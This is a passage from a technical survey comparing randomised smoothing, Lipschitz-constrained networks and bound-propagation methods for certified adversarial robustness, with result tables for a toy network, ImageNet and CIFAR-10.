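Counting passes leaves out some of the computation. LipNeXt adds no passes, but Hu and colleagues report up to five extra matrix multiplications per weight update. The number of training images can also matter more than the number of passes per image. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a large transformer on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 epochs with ten attack steps. If an epoch means 50,000 images, as is usual with generated data, the run took over 10 billion passes. At the speed they report, it would have taken about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large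 cluster of Google's AI chips.

Smoothing also works on text. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a smoothed news-topic classifier that was 91.0% accurate on unaltered articles. Its certified accuracy was 84.7% for one edited token and 14.5% for five.

### The example network

The table gives each method's radius at A = (1, 0) and B. A dash means the radius was calculated for the other norm.

| Method | ℓ2 at A | ℓ2 at B | ℓ∞ at A | ℓ∞ at B |
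|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Slope at the input (no certificate) | 0.5 | infinite | 0.5 | infinite |
| Exact Lipschitz constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product of layer constants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | 0.5 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Network rebuilt with absolute values | 0.5 | 1.41 | – | – |
| IBP | – | – | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| CROWN | – | – | 0.5 | 0.83 |
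| Smoothing, σ = 0.5, 100,000 copies | 0.55 | 1.25 | – | – |

The smoothing row applies to the smoothed classifier, so its radius at A can exceed the original network's true distance.

Dividing an ℓ2 radius by the square root of the number of inputs gives a valid ℓ∞ radius. With two inputs the divisor is √2, so smoothing's ℓ2 radius of 1.25 at B becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.88, which is larger than the one CROWN certifies. The divisor is about 55 on CIFAR-10 and about 388 on ImageNet, so the two-input example makes ℓ2 certificates look far more useful against ℓ∞ attacks than they are for images.

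### ImageNet at ℓ2 radii 0.14 and 1

Zargarbashi and colleagues compare their smoothing result at radius 0.14 (36/255) with published results for Lipschitz networks. The table also includes results at radius 1 from other tests.

| Network | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 1 | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT, best version | 21.7% | not reported | 1 |
| LiResNet (2023) | 35.0% | 14.2% | 1 |
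| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.2% | 22.4% | 1 |
| ResNet-50 with smoothing, σ = 0.5 | 56.08% | 37% | 2,000 at 0.14; 100,000 at 1 |
| Diffusion denoising with smoothing | at least 71.1% | 54.3% | thousands |

The 71.1% is Carlini and colleagues' result at radius 0.5. Every certificate at 0.5 also holds at 0.14, so the same classifier certifies at least as many images at the smaller radius. With the strongest pipeline, smoothing therefore leads LipNeXt by at least about 30 percentage points at 0.14, compared with 15 for the ResNet-50. At radius 1 the lead is about 32 points.

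The comparison isn't like for like, because the networks differ in several ways:

- **Architecture and data.** The denoising pipeline uses a large vision transformer trained on extra images. The ResNet-50 has only about 26 million parameters, so its lead over LipNeXt does not come from size.
- **Training radius.** Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for the two radii. The two ResNet-50 figures come from the same trained weights.
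- **Test images.** Zargarbashi and colleagues used 2,048 images, which gives their 56.08% a standard error of about 1.1 points. This is too small to explain a gap of 15.
- **Guarantee.** LipNeXt's certificates involve no sampling, while each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate too high for security-critical uses. An error rate this small barely affects the accuracy comparison, but it matters if an attacker can submit the same input repeatedly. With fresh noise each time, a thousand attempts would produce at least one false certificate about 63% of the time.

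They also object to how much computation smoothing needs. At the 2019 experiments' rate of 110 seconds per image, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take one processor about 64 days. Most smoothing studies therefore test at most 1,000 images. Counting passes exaggerates the difference in computation, though, because one pass through a two-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes much more computation than one through a ResNet-50.

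The smoothed ResNet-50 certifies 41.12% of images at radius 0.75. LipNeXt certifies almost the same percentage, but at a radius less than a fifth as large. Smoothing is clearly the stronger choice on ImageNet when thousands of passes per input are feasible and a small chance of error is acceptable. LipNeXt is more suitable when only one pass per input is possible.

Better statistics can enlarge randomised smoothing's certified radii without more passes through the network. A program that bounds the runner-up class's probability separately must divide the permitted error among the classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a way to group classes so that the error is typically divided among three to five groups instead of all 1,000 classes.

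The 54.3% at radius 1 may also be out of date. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than diffusion-based smoothing, especially at large radii, and uses much less computation. However, it compares the methods using a classifier the same size as its own model, so this doesn't show that it beats the larger pipeline behind the 54.3%.

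### CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255

RobustBench is a public ranking of defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 adversarially trained networks from its entries up to 2024. The 98 networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 averaged 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% under AutoAttack.

The best of them, from *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024), kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, with 93.6% clean accuracy. *MeanSparse* takes an adversarially trained network and adds a step that removes small deviations of internal features from their averages. Such a step can also flatten gradients, so this network especially needs testing with attacks designed for it. Under 50 steps of PGD it scored 78.21%, about three points more than under AutoAttack.

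The transformer trained by Wu and colleagues came close, with 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy.

SortNet's 40.39% is the highest certified accuracy in these comparisons, about 35 percentage points below the best attacked accuracy. De Palma describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders at this radius and leaves the radius out of his comparison of progress in ReLU networks. Melis and colleagues obtained the best recent ReLU result, 35.84%, with AD-CERT in 2026.

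Any robustness the certified networks have beyond what was proven explains little of this. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 35.3% certified accuracy and 35.4% accuracy under attack for IBP, and 35.3% and 35.7% for SABR. It does not test SortNet.

Every test image belongs in one of four groups:

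| Network | Wrong without an attack | Fooled by an attack | Neither fooled nor certified | Certified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, best on RobustBench | 6.4% | 18.3% | 75.3% | no certificates |
| SABR | 48.0% | 16.3% | 0.4% | 35.3% |

Attacks fooled the two networks on similar shares of images. Nearly all the difference in robust accuracy comes from images that the SABR-trained network misclassifies without any attack, so certified training at this radius mainly lowers clean accuracy.

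For the adversarially trained network, the 18.3% is proven vulnerability and the 75.3% is undecided. Its true robust accuracy would be as low as SortNet's only if undiscovered adversarial examples existed for nearly half of the images that withstood AutoAttack. Better attacks have usually lowered the scores of adversarially trained networks by much less. For example, AutoAttack took three points off the original PGD result for Mądry and colleagues' network. Most of the 75.3% is therefore probably real robustness that nobody can prove, although past results don't rule out a larger drop.

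Training data may explain another part of the 35-point lead, because certified training on CIFAR-10 normally uses only the original images. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer with different mixtures of original and generated images. Its accuracy under 40 steps of PGD rose from 56.85% with original images alone to 73.77% when 90% of the images were generated. That 17-point difference is almost half the lead, but the published scores don't show how much a certified network would gain from the same data at this radius.

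Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, which the ranking does not take into account. Bunzel found an average loss of 7.9 points for the 41 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 whose exact architecture had a published score with ordinary training, and 8.5 points for 30 ImageNet networks at 4/255. These averages do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the reference scores come from different training recipes and sometimes less data.

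### Tests that include several families

Few studies test different families of methods against the same attacks. Lai and colleagues compared BRONet, which has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constraint, with two networks trained for ℓ∞ certificates, testing all three against attacks of ℓ∞ radius 2/255.

| Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAPS | 79.8% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| SABR | 79.5% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
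| BRONet | 81.6% | 68.8% | at most 42.5% |

BRONet's certified figure is converted from its ℓ2 results. An ℓ2 ball needs a radius of about 111/255 to cover the ℓ∞ box, and the network certifies 42.5% at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255. BRONet resisted the attacks slightly better than the specialised networks, but it leaves at least 26 percentage points undecided, compared with about three for SABR.

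This advantage disappears at 8/255, where BRONet's accuracy under attack was only 21.0%. An ℓ2 constraint can therefore help against small ℓ∞ attacks, even though its certificates are weak in that norm.

Networks with an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constraint show a different pattern. Melis and colleagues list results for SortNet beside their own AD-CERT network:

| Test | SortNet, certified | AD-CERT, certified |
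|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.14% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.40% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.94% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.39% | 35.84% |

The choice of method hardly matters on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the ranking reverses as the perturbation radius changes, so a ranking from one benchmark is a poor guide to the ranking on another.

### Smoothing a Lipschitz network

Smoothing works with any base classifier, including one with a Lipschitz constraint. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines convolutions of norm 1 with random noise at the input and inside the network. It reports 41.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 1, compared with 39.1% for the best other smoothing or Lipschitz method it lists.

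The paper states that each block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 and that a stack of such blocks has the same limit. But these limits multiply when blocks are stacked, so the limit for ten blocks is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The certificate that divides the margin by 4 is therefore not proven for a deep network.

Smoothing alone cannot explain all the reported radii either. With σ = 0.25, the table lists 5.42% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2, which is 8σ. The standard procedure would need about 10¹⁶ noisy copies per image to certify that radius.

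Dhar and colleagues also appear to give the wrong ImageNet baseline for ordinary smoothing. For σ = 0.5, they list 45.9% at radius 0.25, 36.8% at 0.5 and 0% at 1, whereas Cohen and colleagues measured 46% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. Dhar and colleagues seem to have listed these figures at half their original radii, which makes ordinary smoothing look much weaker than it is.

There is a sounder reason to combine the methods. Delattre (2025), in *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning*, uses Lipschitz control to reduce the variance of the sampled results. If a score has Lipschitz constant L, Gaussian noise of strength σ gives it a variance of at most L²σ². The average over n noisy copies then has a standard error of at most

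Lσ/√n.

For the example network with σ = 0.5, this is 0.1 with 100 copies and 0.03 with 1,000. Averaging cannot increase the Lipschitz constant, so the margin certificate also applies to the average score. That score is 1.05 at A and −0.95 at B, which gives ℓ2 radii of 0.525 and 0.475 before allowing for sampling error.

With exact probabilities, certifying by votes gives 0.555 and 1.28. In this example, the Lipschitz limit makes the average score easier to estimate, but a certificate based on that limit loses most of smoothing's advantage at B.
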